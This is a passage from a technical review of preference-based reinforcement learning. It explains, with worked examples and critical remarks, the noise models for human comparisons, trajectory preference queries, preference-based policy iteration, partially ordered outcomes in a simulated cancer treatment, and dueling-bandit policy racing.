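Two yes-or-no answers were enough to balance the pole, but they can distinguish at most four cases, so most of the information needed must have come from the nine features and the recorded transitions. One feature already described how close the pole was to its balanced position, and the program only had to learn to give it a high weight. The noise settings made no difference here.

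The bicycle task is a better test because the network controlled two continuous actions. Performance got worse only gradually as the simulated user made more mistakes, but the task makes comparisons clear, since nearly every policy either falls over within 300 steps or stays upright for all 30,000. A learned utility can also be hard to use. A standard algorithm that learns from recorded transitions failed to find a decent policy for the bicycle utility, so Akrour and colleagues instead tried out many policies in the simulator with CMA-ES, the evolution strategy they had compared with APRIL.

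Learning is slow on the grid, taking 30 answers for 25 cells. Akrour and colleagues blame the features, which record the time spent in each cell but not which cells are next to each other. An answer about one corner therefore gives no information about the cell beside it.

### What happens when the learner distrusts the user

The grid also served to test what happens when the program's estimate of the user's competence is wrong. The simulated user made mistakes according to one value of M, and the program assumed another. Each value could be 0.25, 0.5 or 1, where a larger value means a less competent user.

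As expected, the program learned fastest from competent users, and it learned more slowly when it underestimated their competence, because it gave their answers less weight. Surprisingly, underestimated users also made more mistakes. A user with an M of 0.25 gave more wrong answers when the program assumed an M of 1 than when it assumed 0.25. Akrour and colleagues explain this by the questions she received. When the program assumed 1, it learned slowly and kept showing her poor trajectories, which are hard to tell apart. With the correct value, it soon showed her trajectories with clear differences, which she judged correctly, and so it learned faster still.

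This is an argument for trusting the user, but the program never assumed a smaller M than the user's, so nobody tested what happens when it overestimates her. The formula suggests that this could be worse. If her M is 1, she gets a pair with a margin of 0.3 wrong about 17% of the time. An assumed M of 0.25 gives such a mistake zero probability, so a single one would rule out her true utility. On their conference poster, Akrour and colleagues recommend trusting the expert "to a limited extent" and report that all the experts, including themselves, made mistakes.

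### How people's mistakes differ from the models

The simulated users made mistakes exactly as the learner's formula assumed. Most later evidence about real people comes from other tasks, and it suggests that the margin explains only some of their mistakes.

People contradict themselves. For *Video2World* (2026), raters compared interactive worlds that coding agents had built from videos. When twelve questions were repeated without notice, the raters gave the same answer to only eight. All three raters agreed on 31 of 81 comparisons. The repeats are too few for a reliable error rate, and some of the disagreement between raters may reflect taste. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expert users judged simulated robots by a stated criterion, so wrong answers could be counted. They got 12.8% wrong when they compared two robots at a time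 and 10.8% wrong with a tool for comparing groups.

In all the formulas above, the error rate depends only on the difference in utility. *Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction* (2025) found that raters tend to rank all solutions below some level of quality as equal. Two bad trajectories may then get a tie even if the margin between them is large, while two good ones with the same margin get a clear answer. This supports what Akrour and colleagues thought about early questions, but their noise model can't capture it because it predicts the same error rate for both pairs.

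Some departures are systematic. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which five volunteers compared robot movements, with each movement's return displayed on the screen. For some pairs, most volunteers chose the movement with the lower return because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. None of the noise models discussed here would predict such a majority, since each gives the better option at least a 50% chance of being chosen. More answers of this kind would make the learned utility worse if the return is what the designer wants. But if the volunteers' judgement is the standard, they made no mistake, and the return left out something that mattered to them.

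The logistic model also treats reliable choices as evidence of large differences. If an expert watched two carries side by side that were identical except that one arrived a second earlier, she would choose the faster one nearly every time, and the program would infer that one second matters a great deal. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes this objection about language models and reports that the logistic model poorly predicted how strongly people said they preferred one answer to another.

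The choice of questions affects how many of them people can answer. A common rule is to ask about the pair of trajectories on which several learned utilities disagree most. *CLARIFY* (2025) compared this rule with one that favours clearly different trajectories. Depending on the task, a simulated user could tell the two trajectories apart in only 13% to 32% of the first rule's questions, against 47% to 76% of the second's. In tests on three tasks, people also answered more of the second rule's questions, and their answers agreed with the true reward more often. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), which teaches four-legged robots to walk, addresses the problem by training a new policy from scratch after each update, so that the user sees behaviours that differ more.

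Wrong answers still cause problems for newer methods. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates mistakes that depend on particular features or on how similar two trajectories are. In some of these settings, a leading method designed to withstand noise performed much worse. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2026), in *PB²*, found that existing methods also perform substantially worse when people misjudge similar trajectories. Their method trains a population of varied policies to give the user clearer choices.

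## Learning a policy from comparisons of short snippets

In the bicycle test of Programming by Feedback, a successful ride lasted 30,000 steps, or several minutes of cycling. The user was simulated, but a person would have had to watch a whole ride and remember an earlier one to give a single answer. In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli proposed showing the expert only a few seconds at a time, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. In what they call a trajectory preference query, the expert sees two snippets that start in the same state and says which one is more like the behaviour she wants.

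Wilson and colleagues thought PPL was too demanding for the expert, who had to rank whole trajectories. These trajectories have to be long enough to show how often a policy visits each kind of state, but a snippet can be much shorter than the task.

Their program also skips the utility function. It keeps a posterior distribution over the policy's parameters, so it doesn't need a second stage to search for a high-utility policy.

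### An expert with a policy in mind

The method assumes that the expert has in mind a target policy with unknown parameters θ* and can tell which of two snippets is closer to what that policy would do.

To make "closer" precise, Wilson and colleagues first define the distance between two snippets. They compare the states and actions step by step and add up the differences:

f(τ₁, τ₂) = Σₜ ( ‖s₁ₜ − s₂ₜ‖ + ‖a₁ₜ − a₂ₜ‖ ),

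where the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. The target policy may behave differently each time it runs, so the dissimilarity between a snippet τ and the target is an average,

d(τ, θ*) = E[f(τ, τ*)],

over the snippets τ* of the same length that the target policy might produce from the same starting state. The expert then prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂ | θ*) = Φ( [d(τ₂, θ*) − d(τ₁, θ*)] / σ ).

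This is the normal-error formula from the previous section, with the difference between the two dissimilarities as the margin. In all their tests, σ was 1.

Suppose the robot arm moves the cup along a straight line. The state is its position in decimetres, and the action is how far it moves in one step. The expert's target policy moves the arm 1 decimetre at every step. The program shows her two snippets of two steps each, a fast one and one in which the arm halts.

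| | Positions | Moves | Dissimilarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target policy | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | – |
| Fast snippet | 1.5, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | (0.5 + 1) + (0.5 + 0.5) = 2.5 |
| Halting snippet | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | (0 + 1) + (0 + 1) = 2 |

The margin is 0.5 in favour of the halting snippet, so the model predicts that the expert will choose it 69% of the time. A model based on summed reward would predict no preference, because neither snippet spills anything and both take the same time. Someone who only wants the cup on the table would probably choose the fast snippet, because it gets further.

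Under this model, a snippet can lose a comparison because it does the task better than the target policy does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the assumption as a reward function that equals the distance to some unknown target policy. The assumption suits an expert who wants the cup carried in one particular way better than one who cares only about time and spills.

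The averaging in d can also produce odd predictions when the target policy varies. Suppose a chair stands in the way, and the target policy moves the arm 1 decimetre to the left of it half the time and 1 decimetre to the right the other half. A snippet in which the arm moves left matches the target exactly half the time and is off by 2 in position and 2 in movement the other half. That is a total of 0 or 4, so the average is 2. A snippet in which the arm heads straight for the chair is always off by 1 in position and 1 in movement, which also totals 2. The model therefore predicts that the expert is equally likely to choose either snippet.

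### Sampling policies from the posterior

In the tests, the policy was a softmax rule over features φ(s) of the state, with a separate list of weights θ_a for each action:

π(a | s, θ) = exp[θ_a·φ(s)] / Σ_b exp[θ_b·φ(s)].

Before any answers, each weight has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2. If all the weights are 0, every action is equally likely, so this prior leans towards policies that act partly at random. After n answers,

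P(θ | answers) ∝ P(θ) ∏ᵢ Φ(zᵢ),

where zᵢ is the margin, under θ and divided by σ, by which the snippet she preferred in answer i is closer to the target.

One answer can change this posterior a little or a lot. Suppose there are only two possible target policies, equally likely at first: a careful one that moves 1 decimetre per step and a brisk one that moves 1.5. If the expert chooses the fast snippet, the brisk policy becomes about three times as probable as the careful one. If she chooses the halting snippet, the careful policy becomes about 200,000 times as probable as the brisk one. This is because the brisk policy would reproduce the fast snippet exactly and is 4.5 away from the halting one, and under the normal model a mistake at that margin is almost impossible. An expert who wanted the brisk policy but chose the halting snippet by mistake would therefore nearly rule out the policy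 she wanted.

With 16 or 100 weights, the program can't list every possible policy, so it samples from the posterior by Hybrid Monte Carlo. This standard method treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a landscape where lower ground means higher probability. The program gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a number of small steps, and then either accepts the end point as the next sample or keeps the old position. Over many repetitions, the number of samples in each region is roughly in proportion to the region's posterior probability. Because the ball follows the slope of the ground, it can travel far without ending up somewhere improbable.

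The slope depends on how the dissimilarity d changes with the weights, which follows from its definition:

∂d/∂θ = E[ f(τ, τ*) Σₖ ∂ log π(aₖ | sₖ, θ)/∂θ ],

where the states and actions are those of τ*. (Wilson and colleagues print a minus sign in front of the average, which doesn't follow from their definition of d.) The transition probabilities drop out of the sum because they don't depend on θ. The program therefore needs no equations for how the robot's world works, as long as it can collect sample runs and average over them.

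The program has to repeat these runs for every set of weights it visits, each time starting exactly where the expert's snippets began. If she has answered 50 questions and the program uses 20 runs for each starting state, a single slope takes 1,000 short runs, and each new sample takes several slopes. The method therefore needs a simulator that can start in any chosen state. On a real arm, somebody would have to return the cup to the same position, speed and tilt before every run. The simulator has to produce many trajectories that the expert never sees, so when Wirth and colleagues write that the sampling requires no new trajectories, this is true only of trajectories she has to judge.

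To choose a final policy, the program draws a large number of samples and returns the one with the highest posterior probability.

### Disagreement and change of belief

A question consists of a starting state and two snippets, and most possible questions are useless. If the cup is already on the floor, for example, all policies look alike. Wilson and colleagues therefore give the program a distribution from which to draw starting states. The designer can choose a distribution that excludes hopeless situations or simply set a range for each part of the state.

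Their first selection rule is query by disagreement:

1. Draw a starting state, and draw two policies from the posterior.
2. Run both policies several times from that state and find the average distance f between their snippets.
3. If this average exceeds a threshold, run each policy once more and show the expert the two results.
4. Otherwise, return to step 1. If a set number of attempts all fall short, use the state and policies with the largest disagreement.

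Wilson and colleagues chose the threshold so that Φ(threshold/σ) = 0.95, which is a distance of about 1.64 when σ is 1. If one of the two policies were the expert's target and always behaved in the same way, she would recognise it at least 95% of the time. The rule therefore avoids pairs of snippets that look almost the same. They found that the two policies it selected often came from quite different regions of high probability.

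However, a question comparing two policies that disagree strongly may not be a good one. If 99 of 100 sampled policies carry the cup in much the same way and one swings it about, pairs of ordinary policies will fall below the disagreement threshold, and the program will keep drawing until a pair includes the odd one. The expert's answer will then most likely confirm what the other 99 samples already predicted.

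The second rule, expected belief change, takes this into account. The program generates a set of candidate questions and estimates how much the answer to each would alter the posterior. For an answer y, the change is

V(y) = ∫ | P(θ | answers) − P(θ | answers, y) | dθ,

and the score of the question is the average of V over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the program thinks they are. The program shows the expert the question with the highest score.

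If the 99 ordinary policies give one answer a probability of 95% and the odd one gives it 5%, the score is only about 0.04. A question that splits the policies evenly, with each half giving a different answer a probability of 95%, scores 0.9.

To calculate V, the program can reuse the samples it has instead of sampling a new posterior for each possible answer. This works because an answer multiplies the probability of a policy by P(y | θ)/P(y), the probability of the answer under that policy divided by its overall probability. The program estimates the remaining constants from samples of the prior. For every candidate question, it still has to work out how far both snippets are from what each sampled policy would do, whereas query by disagreement compares only two policies at a time. Wilson and colleagues report that expected belief change took about ten times as long to compute.

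Both rules are meant to identify the target policy, including details that don't affect the quality of the result. If passing the chair on either side were equally good, but the expert's target always passed on the left, the program might ask several questions to find that out. APRIL's expected utility of selection would give such questions no value, because neither answer would improve the carry.

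### Four simulated tasks

Wilson and colleagues tested the method on four standard problems. In one, called acrobot, a two-part robot hangs from a bar by its hands and must get into a balanced handstand by applying force only at its hips. In cart-pole, the program moves a cart to keep a pole upright and the cart near the middle. In the bicycle problem, the rider turns the handlebars or shifts his weight, and a ride ends when the bicycle leans more than 12 degrees.

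| Task | State | Features per action | Policy parameters | Steps in a snippet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 4 numbers | 4 | 12 | 10 |
| Mountain Car | 2 numbers | 8 | 16 | 10 |
| Cart-pole | 4 numbers | 4 | 12 | 10 or 20 |
| Bicycle | 4 numbers | 20 | 100 | 300 |

The paper gives both lengths for the cart-pole snippets, and it reports averages over 20 runs in one passage and over 50 in another. The bicycle snippets contain many steps because the simulator's steps are very short. Each snippet covers 1% of a full ride.

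A program answered all the questions by sampling from the response formula, with a hand-designed, nearly optimal policy as the target. The learner never received the reward, which Wilson and colleagues used only to score the policies it produced. They compared their two rules with a random one, which drew a starting state and then two policies from the prior.

The program learned to perform as well as the target policy on all four tasks, even with random questions. Selecting questions carefully helped most in Mountain Car and cart-pole. In Mountain Car, the program needed more than 500 random questions to do as well as it did with 50 chosen by expected belief change. Wilson and colleagues found that many of the random questions compared snippets that were hard to tell apart, and that later questions resembled earlier ones. They attribute this to plateaus, large regions of the parameter space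 in which all the policies behave almost identically.

The saving of more than 90% is probably due in part to the design of the random rule. That rule always drew its policies from the prior, so it kept showing the near-random driving that the prior favours, even after hundreds of answers had made such driving improbable. The two active rules drew their policies from the posterior and also selected among the questions. A third comparison, with posterior policies and no selection, would have separated the two effects.

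In the acrobot problem, 25 random questions were enough to find the target behaviour, a handstand, which left little to gain from choosing questions more carefully. The 25 answers contain at most 25 bits of information, or about two for each of the 12 parameters, so the handstand can't have depended on precise parameter values.

Careful selection also made little difference on the bicycle, although its policy had by far the most parameters. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the starting states and the length of the snippets. From most positions, the bicycle goes into a spiral that no rider can correct, so even very different policies look the same. They therefore started snippets only when the bicycle was nearly balanced. From there, 300 steps are enough to tell a poor rider from a better one, and better riders are not rare, so random questions work well.

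Expected belief change did slightly better than query by disagreement on every task except the bicycle, but it took ten times the computation. For most purposes, the improvement seems too small to justify that, unless the expert's time is very expensive.

### Answers drawn from the learner's own formula

The simulated expert measured distance the same way as the learner and made errors according to the same formula. The tests therefore show that the sampling works and that a moderate number of answers can be enough if the assumptions hold. They give no evidence that people judge snippets by their likeness to a fixed policy. Wirth and Fürnkranz noted the dependence on a known target policy in their survey the following year. Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether the method could handle complex tasks or work with real human feedback.

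These tests were easier on the learner than those in Programming by Feedback, where Akrour and colleagues at least gave it a wrong estimate of the user's competence. Even a test with a simulated expert who judged by summed reward would have been informative. In the cup example, she would have been indifferent between the fast snippet and the halting one, but the learner would have treated her arbitrary choice as evidence about her target. If she had happened to choose the halting snippet, the learner would have almost ruled out a brisk policy.

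The choice of starting states also helps. For the bicycle, the designers knew which states were recoverable and gave the program only those. Four numbers describe the bicycle's state, so it is easy to set a sensible range for each. When a state has many dimensions, most combinations of values are impossible. Drawing every joint angle of a walking robot at random would usually produce a robot in mid-fall or with a leg through the floor. Christiano and colleagues give this as a reason for taking their snippets from runs that the learner had already made.

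### When distance is a poor guide to likeness

Wirth and colleagues doubt that the distance would work on larger problems. A designer needs to know a lot about the task to define a meaningful distance, and they consider straight-line distance hard to use when the state has many continuous dimensions. If the state isn't a list of continuous quantities, there may be no obvious distance to use.

One difficulty is that the sum mixes quantities with different units. In the cup example, measuring position in centimetres and leaving the movements in decimetres would make the positions count ten times as much. Even Mountain Car has this problem. In the usual version of the game, ten steps of full power forwards and ten steps of full power backwards lead to states that differ by a total of only about 0.5. If the program represents the two actions as 1 and −1, they differ by a total of 20. The distance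 then depends almost entirely on which way the engine was pushing, which a person watching the car can hardly see.

Comparing snippets step by step also penalises differences in timing. If an acrobot swings exactly as the target policy does but starts half a swing late, it will be moving in the opposite direction at almost every step, so the distance would be very large, although an expert would probably recognise the swing at once. With camera images, a small sideways shift can change nearly every pixel without changing the scene. Wilson and colleagues say that their model could use a more sophisticated distance, but they didn't test one.

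A later method keeps the idea that a good policy should be closer to the preferred snippet, and measures closeness without comparing states. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, take each state recorded in a snippet and compare the action recorded there with the action that the policy would choose:

d(π, τ) = average over t of E[ ‖ã − aₜ‖ ],

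where the policy π draws the action ã in the snippet's own state sₜ. The program doesn't have to run the policy at all, so it needs neither a simulator nor a special starting state. In the cup example, the moves of the fast snippet differ from the target's by 0.5 each, and those of the halting snippet by 0 and 1. Both snippets are therefore at a distance of 0.5, and position no longer tips the balance.

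For each comparison, training increases the score

log( exp[−d(π, better)] / ( exp[−d(π, better)] + exp[−λ d(π, worse)] ) ),

with λ between 0 and 1. If λ were 1, the score would stay the same when the policy moved equally far away from both snippets, and the policy could drift away from behaviour that the expert liked. A smaller λ penalises this drift.

In these experiments, people made between 100 and 500 comparisons per task. The tasks included simulated walking robots, a robot arm in a kitchen, and a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom that had to handle a pen. The program first trained a classifier on these comparisons, then used it to label many more pairs of snippets from a large collection of recorded behaviour. An and colleagues report that the method matched or outperformed earlier preference-based methods on every task. On the tasks with the most dimensions, it also outperformed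 methods that had access to the true reward.

Human demonstrations in the recordings for the hand and the kitchen helped the learner. It had to learn which parts of the recorded behaviour to imitate, whereas Wilson and colleagues' program started from policies that acted almost at random.

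## Ranking actions and policies without a utility function

Wilson and colleagues did not use a utility function, but their program still had to calculate the distance between snippets. Other researchers in the same period tried to avoid numerical scores for behaviour altogether. Some of their methods rank the actions available in each state, and others rank whole policies.

### Outcomes that have no price

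Zhao and colleagues had to assign a reward of −60 to a patient's death only because their learner added deaths, tumour sizes and toxicity into one sum. A learner that compares treatments directly does not need such a number. Fürnkranz and colleagues make a similar point about games, where looking a few moves ahead may show that one move is better than another long before anyone can say by how much.

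A numerical score also forces an order on treatments that a doctor may decline to rank, such as one with lower toxicity and one that leaves a smaller tumour. These treatments are incomparable to that doctor, which is different from being equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly smaller tumour under either treatment would settle the choice, but a doctor who can't weigh tumour size against toxicity still couldn't choose. An ordering that leaves some pairs unranked is called a partial order.

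With a partial order, the program can't compare policies by their average return. Fürnkranz and colleagues use stochastic dominance instead. One policy dominates another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely as the other to produce that outcome or a better one. The table shows their rule applied to two policies for treating a patient.

| Outcome | Probability: first / second policy | Probability of this or better: first / second policy |
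|---|---|---|
| Patient dies | 0.1 / 0.4 | 1 / 1 |
| Survives, small tumour, high toxicity | 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.7 / 0.5 |
| Survives, large tumour, low toxicity | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.7 / 0.2 |
| Survives, small tumour, low toxicity | 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.1 |

The first policy dominates the second, and showing this doesn't require assigning a numerical value to death. But if one policy always led to a small tumour with high toxicity and another to a large tumour with low toxicity, neither would dominate, so there may be no single best policy.

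Researchers still object to using scores. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues argue for learning directly from comparisons because a learned reward model can be wrong and vulnerable to reward hacking.

### Preference-based policy iteration

Cheng and colleagues presented a method for ranking actions in 2011, and Fürnkranz and colleagues published a fuller version in 2012. It modifies an older method by Lagoudakis and Parr, which trains a classifier to predict the best action in each state. The new method, preference-based policy iteration, learns from pairs of actions:

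1. Draw a sample of states.
2. In each state, try every action several times, following the current policy after the first step. Each such run is a rollout.
3. Compare the rollouts for every pair of actions. If a statistical test finds a clear winner, record that this action is better in this state.
4. For each pair of actions, train a classifier that predicts from the state which of the two is better.
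5. Let the new policy take the action that gets the most votes from the classifiers.
6. Repeat with the new policy until it stops improving.

Credit assignment is simple here because the rollouts for two actions start in the same state and follow the same policy after the first step. If one set of rollouts is better, the difference is due to either the first action or chance.

Suppose a robot is carrying a full cup at moderate speed and can slow down, keep its speed or speed up. The program runs ten rollouts for each action and compares each pair of actions rollout by rollout. Slowing down and keeping the same speed each beat speeding up in nine of ten comparisons, while slowing down beats keeping the same speed in six. A fair coin gives nine or more heads in ten tosses about 1% of the time, but six or more about 38% of the time. The program therefore records that both other actions are preferred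 to speeding up, but records no preference between those two. A classifier trained only on the best action in each state would learn nothing from this state, because no action is clearly better than all the others.

Once the classifiers have learned from many states, they can vote on a new one. Each gives a number f(a, b) between 0 and 1 for how strongly it favours action a over b, with f(b, a) = 1 − f(a, b). The total for an action is

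F(a) = Σ f(a, b), summed over all other actions b.

Suppose the classifiers give 0.6 for slowing down over keeping speed, 0.9 for slowing down over speeding up, and 0.8 for keeping speed over speeding up. Slowing down then gets 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 votes, keeping speed gets 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and speeding up gets 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the robot slows down. The totals also give a complete order of the actions, which the program can use to choose the alternative to explore next. Predicting an order of fixed options from a description of the situation is called label ranking.

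With k actions, the program needs k(k − 1)/2 classifiers, which is 3 for three actions and 136 for seventeen. Fürnkranz and colleagues advise against the method for very large sets of actions, because storing the classifiers takes too much memory. The method also requires a simulator that can start a rollout in any sampled state, which they call a strong requirement.

### Balancing poles and driving cars with more actions

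The first case study tested whether comparisons between mediocre actions are useful. The program had to balance a pole on a cart for more than 1,000 steps, or get the car in Mountain Car to the goal in fewer than 75 steps. Fürnkranz and colleagues divided the usual range of forces into 3, 5, 9 or 17 actions and added random noise to each action. They tried 75 combinations of number of states, number of rollouts and strictness of the statistical test, and ran each combination ten times.

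Three learners received the same rollouts. The first learned only the best action in a state, if there was a clear one. The second received the same information as pairs, with the best action beating each of the others. The third, the full method, used every pair with a clear winner. The first two succeeded less often as the number of actions grew, while the full method's highest success rate stayed about the same. The full method's advantage therefore came from the additional comparisons, not from the change to pairwise classifiers. The next table shows how much of the information each approach could use.

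| Task | Actions | States used: best action only / all pairs | Pairs used: best action only / all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 3 | 59% / 74% | 39% / 63% |
| Pole | 9 | 27% / 78% | 6% / 54% |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 32% / 45% | 21% / 35% |
| Mountain Car | 9 | 15% / 54% | 3% / 28% |

The nine actions in the pole task form 36 pairs. In an average state, the full method learned from about 20 of these pairs, while the other two methods learned from about 2.

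Wilson and colleagues objected that the program computed these comparisons from known rewards instead of asking a person. Fürnkranz and colleagues used rewards because they wanted to compare their method with the older one, which works only with rewards. But the test doesn't show how much work the method would be for an expert. With three actions and ten rollouts for each, a single state requires 30 comparisons. A sample of 50 states requires 1,500, plus new ones after every change of policy, whereas APRIL learned Mountain Car from about 15.

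In another test, the program compared only two randomly chosen actions in each state. It learned about as much from each recorded preference, but it needed more simulated steps. This would suit cases where the expert's time is more valuable than the simulator's, although each recorded preference still summarises at least ten rollouts per action.

### Cancer treatment with partly ordered outcomes

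The second case study used no numerical reward. In Zhao and colleagues' model, a patient might start with a tumour of size 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5. After a month on the highest dose, 1.0, the tumour shrinks to 0.98 but toxicity rises to 1.25. After a month on a dose of 0.1, the tumour grows to 2.06 and toxicity falls to 0.17.

Fürnkranz and colleagues compared two six-month treatments by a fixed rule. If the patient survives only one of them, that one is better. If the patient dies in both, they are incomparable. If the patient survives both, one treatment is better only if it is at least as good on both the highest toxicity during treatment and the final tumour size, and better on one of them. APRIL's version of the test instead added the final tumour size and toxicity.

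The program chose among doses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. For each pair of doses in a state, it compared ten pairs of simulated treatments and recorded a preference if one dose won significantly more often. Fürnkranz and colleagues then tested the learned policy on 200 new virtual patients. No fixed dose was better than the learned policy on both toxicity and tumour size, and no random mixture of the fixed doses could match it on both. The same was not true of a policy that chose doses at random. The learned policy also had the best average rank for survival, significantly ahead of the fixed and random policies.

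These were weak competitors, since none of them adjusted the dose to the patient. The model also limits how much a policy can reduce deaths, because the monthly risk of death depends on the sum of tumour size and toxicity, and in the example that sum is about 2.23 after either dose. While there is still a tumour, the choice of dose affects survival only in later months.

The rule gives survival absolute priority in each comparison, but the program then counts how many comparisons each dose wins. Suppose 5% of patients die on one dose and 1% on another, and the more dangerous dose causes less toxicity and leaves smaller tumours whenever the patient survives. The more dangerous dose would win about 95% of the comparisons, so the program would choose it although five times as many patients die. Counting wins therefore reintroduces an exchange rate, which nobody chose, between deaths and other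 outcomes. Stochastic dominance would leave these two doses incomparable, but the algorithm doesn't use it.

### Getting more from each answer

Preference-based policy iteration uses a comparison of two rollouts only to judge the first action, although the comparison also contains information about every later decision. Wirth (2017), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, calls the method fairly inefficient for this reason and because it discards all earlier training data after each policy change.

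Wirth and Fürnkranz had proposed a remedy in *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for Learning from Preference-based Feedback* (2013). Suppose two trajectories pass through the same K states but take different actions there. If the expert prefers the first trajectory, its action in each of these states was probably the better one. To calculate how probable this is, they make the following assumptions:

- The reason for the expert's preference lies in the shared states. This requires the robot to act optimally everywhere else, so the program follows the best policy it has learned so far.
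- Before the answer, either action is equally likely to be the better one in each shared state.
- The probability that the expert prefers a trajectory equals the share of these states in which it took the better action.

The last assumption works as if she picked one shared state at random and preferred whichever trajectory acted better there. The chance that she picked a given state is 1/K, and in that case her answer reveals the better action for certain. If she picked a different one, her answer says nothing about this state, and the chance stays at 1/2. The probability that the preferred trajectory took the better action in this state is therefore

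1/K + (1 − 1/K) × 1/2 = (K + 1)/(2K).

This probability is 1 for one shared state, 0.75 for two, and 0.55 for ten. With ten shared states, one answer gives ten action comparisons instead of one, but each is only slightly better than a guess. The total advantage over guessing is the same (10 × 0.05 = 1 × 0.5), so the method spreads the information in an answer over more states without adding any. It needs fewer trajectory comparisons when the same states appear in many trajectories, because weak evidence from different answers then adds up.

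A second method, every-visit preference Monte Carlo or *EPMC* (2013), replaces these probabilities with an estimate of how much better one action is than another. It assumes that all steps of a trajectory earn about the same reward, so the return from any point onwards depends on the number of steps left. This assumption suits a task such as finding the shortest route, but it suits the cup example less well because a spill makes one step much worse than the others.

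*EPMC* learned better than the probabilistic method on the standard Mountain Car, pole-balancing and acrobot tasks. It learned somewhat more slowly than SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm that receives numerical rewards, but found policies that were almost as good or better.

Both methods also need fewer rollouts because they start from one state per round and try only selected actions. However, they require discrete states. Two robot arms with continuous positions and speeds would almost never pass through exactly the same state, so the designer must first divide the possible states into cells.

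### Racing policies against one another

A program can run whole policies, rather than judge single actions, and keep the policies that win most often. This is related to the bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player tries several machines, or arms, to find out which pays best. In a version called dueling bandits, the player learns only which of two arms did better. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods for this problem.

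Here each arm is a policy, and each run of the policy produces a trajectory to compare. Busa-Fekete and colleagues introduced the approach in 2013 and analysed it more fully in a longer version, *Evolutionary Direct Policy Search using a Preference-based Racing Algorithm* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2014). In each round, CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that APRIL was compared with, proposes seven policies. A race finds the best three, which CMA-ES uses to propose new ones. CMA-ES needs only the ranking, so comparisons can replace returns without changing the rest of the search.

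A race works as follows:

1. Run every policy whose place is still uncertain once more.
2. For each undecided pair, estimate the probability that a run of one policy is better than a run of the other. Count incomparable runs as half a win for each.
3. Calculate a confidence interval around this estimate. If it lies entirely above or below 1/2, the pair is decided.
4. Select a policy once it is almost certainly among the best three, and drop it once it almost certainly isn't.
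5. Stop when all places are settled or the policies have reached the maximum number of runs.

With K policies, n runs of each so far, a maximum of M runs each, and an allowed error probability δ for the whole race, the interval extends on either side of the estimate by

√( ln(2K²M/δ) / (2n) ).

In their cancer test, Busa-Fekete and colleagues used K = 7, δ = 0.2 and at most 100 runs per policy. Even after 100 runs each, the interval extends 0.23 in both directions, so a policy must win at least 73% of its comparisons with another before the pair is decided. The group used some refinements that narrow the interval, but two policies of similar quality remain hard to separate.

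### When preferences form a cycle

Even if the expert ranks all trajectories consistently, the policies can form a cycle. Suppose she ranks nine carries from 1, the worst, to 9, the best, and three policies each produce three of them equally often:

- The first policy produces carries 2, 4 and 9.
- The second produces 1, 6 and 8.
- The third produces 3, 5 and 7.

The first policy beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five. "The best policy" then has no clear meaning, even though each comparison is sensible.

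Busa-Fekete and colleagues borrow two ideas from voting theory. A Condorcet winner is a candidate whom no other candidate beats in a two-way contest. If there isn't one, the Smith set is the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. If a fourth policy lost to all three policies in the example, the Smith set would contain the first three.

The race ranks policies by how many others they beat, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the example, the first three policies each beat two others and the fourth beats none. Members of the Smith set always rank above the other policies under this rule, so the race keeps all of them if it has room and otherwise keeps only members of the set. These guarantees hold with probability at least 1 − δ if the race is allowed enough runs. But the ranking depends on which policies take part, so adding an eighth policy to a race could change the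 order of the other seven.

A mixture can also break a cycle. If the robot picks one of the three policies at random before each carry, none of them beats this mixture more than half the time. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove that such an unbeaten mixture exists whenever small changes in the policy's parameters cause only small changes in what the robot does and the parameters stay within a closed, bounded range, but the race doesn't search for mixtures.

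### How many runs a race needs

The number of runs depends on the closest contest. Let Δ be the smallest amount by which any pair's win probability differs from 1/2. Busa-Fekete and colleagues state that the race finds the right policies with probability at least 1 − δ after about

K/(4Δ²) × ln(2K²M/δ)

runs in total, if M is large enough. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs. For seven policies, a gap of 0.1, a δ of 0.2 and a maximum of 5,000 runs, the formula gives 368 runs per policy.

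The constant in this bound seems too small. After 368 runs, the confidence interval extends 0.14 on either side of the estimate, so a policy that wins 60% of the time would usually remain undecided. The intervals imply a bound eight times as large, or about 2,900 runs per policy, with the same dependence on the gap.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues first compared the preference-based race with an older race that uses numerical values. Each race had to find the best five of ten random quantities, with at most 300 samples of each, and the group averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. The preference-based race needed fewer samples and was usually at least as accurate, probably partly because the older race's confidence intervals widen with the range of possible values. In one of the two tests, that range had no natural limit, and the group set it to 8.

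They then returned to the cancer model and compared treatments by the same rule as Fürnkranz and colleagues. The policy used only two parameters to calculate the dose from tumour size and toxicity, so the search was fairly easy. Each method could simulate 10,000 treatments. None of the other methods found a policy better on both toxicity and tumour size. SARSA(λ) collected numerical reward fastest, but both preference-based methods kept more patients alive during the first 4,000 simulated treatments.

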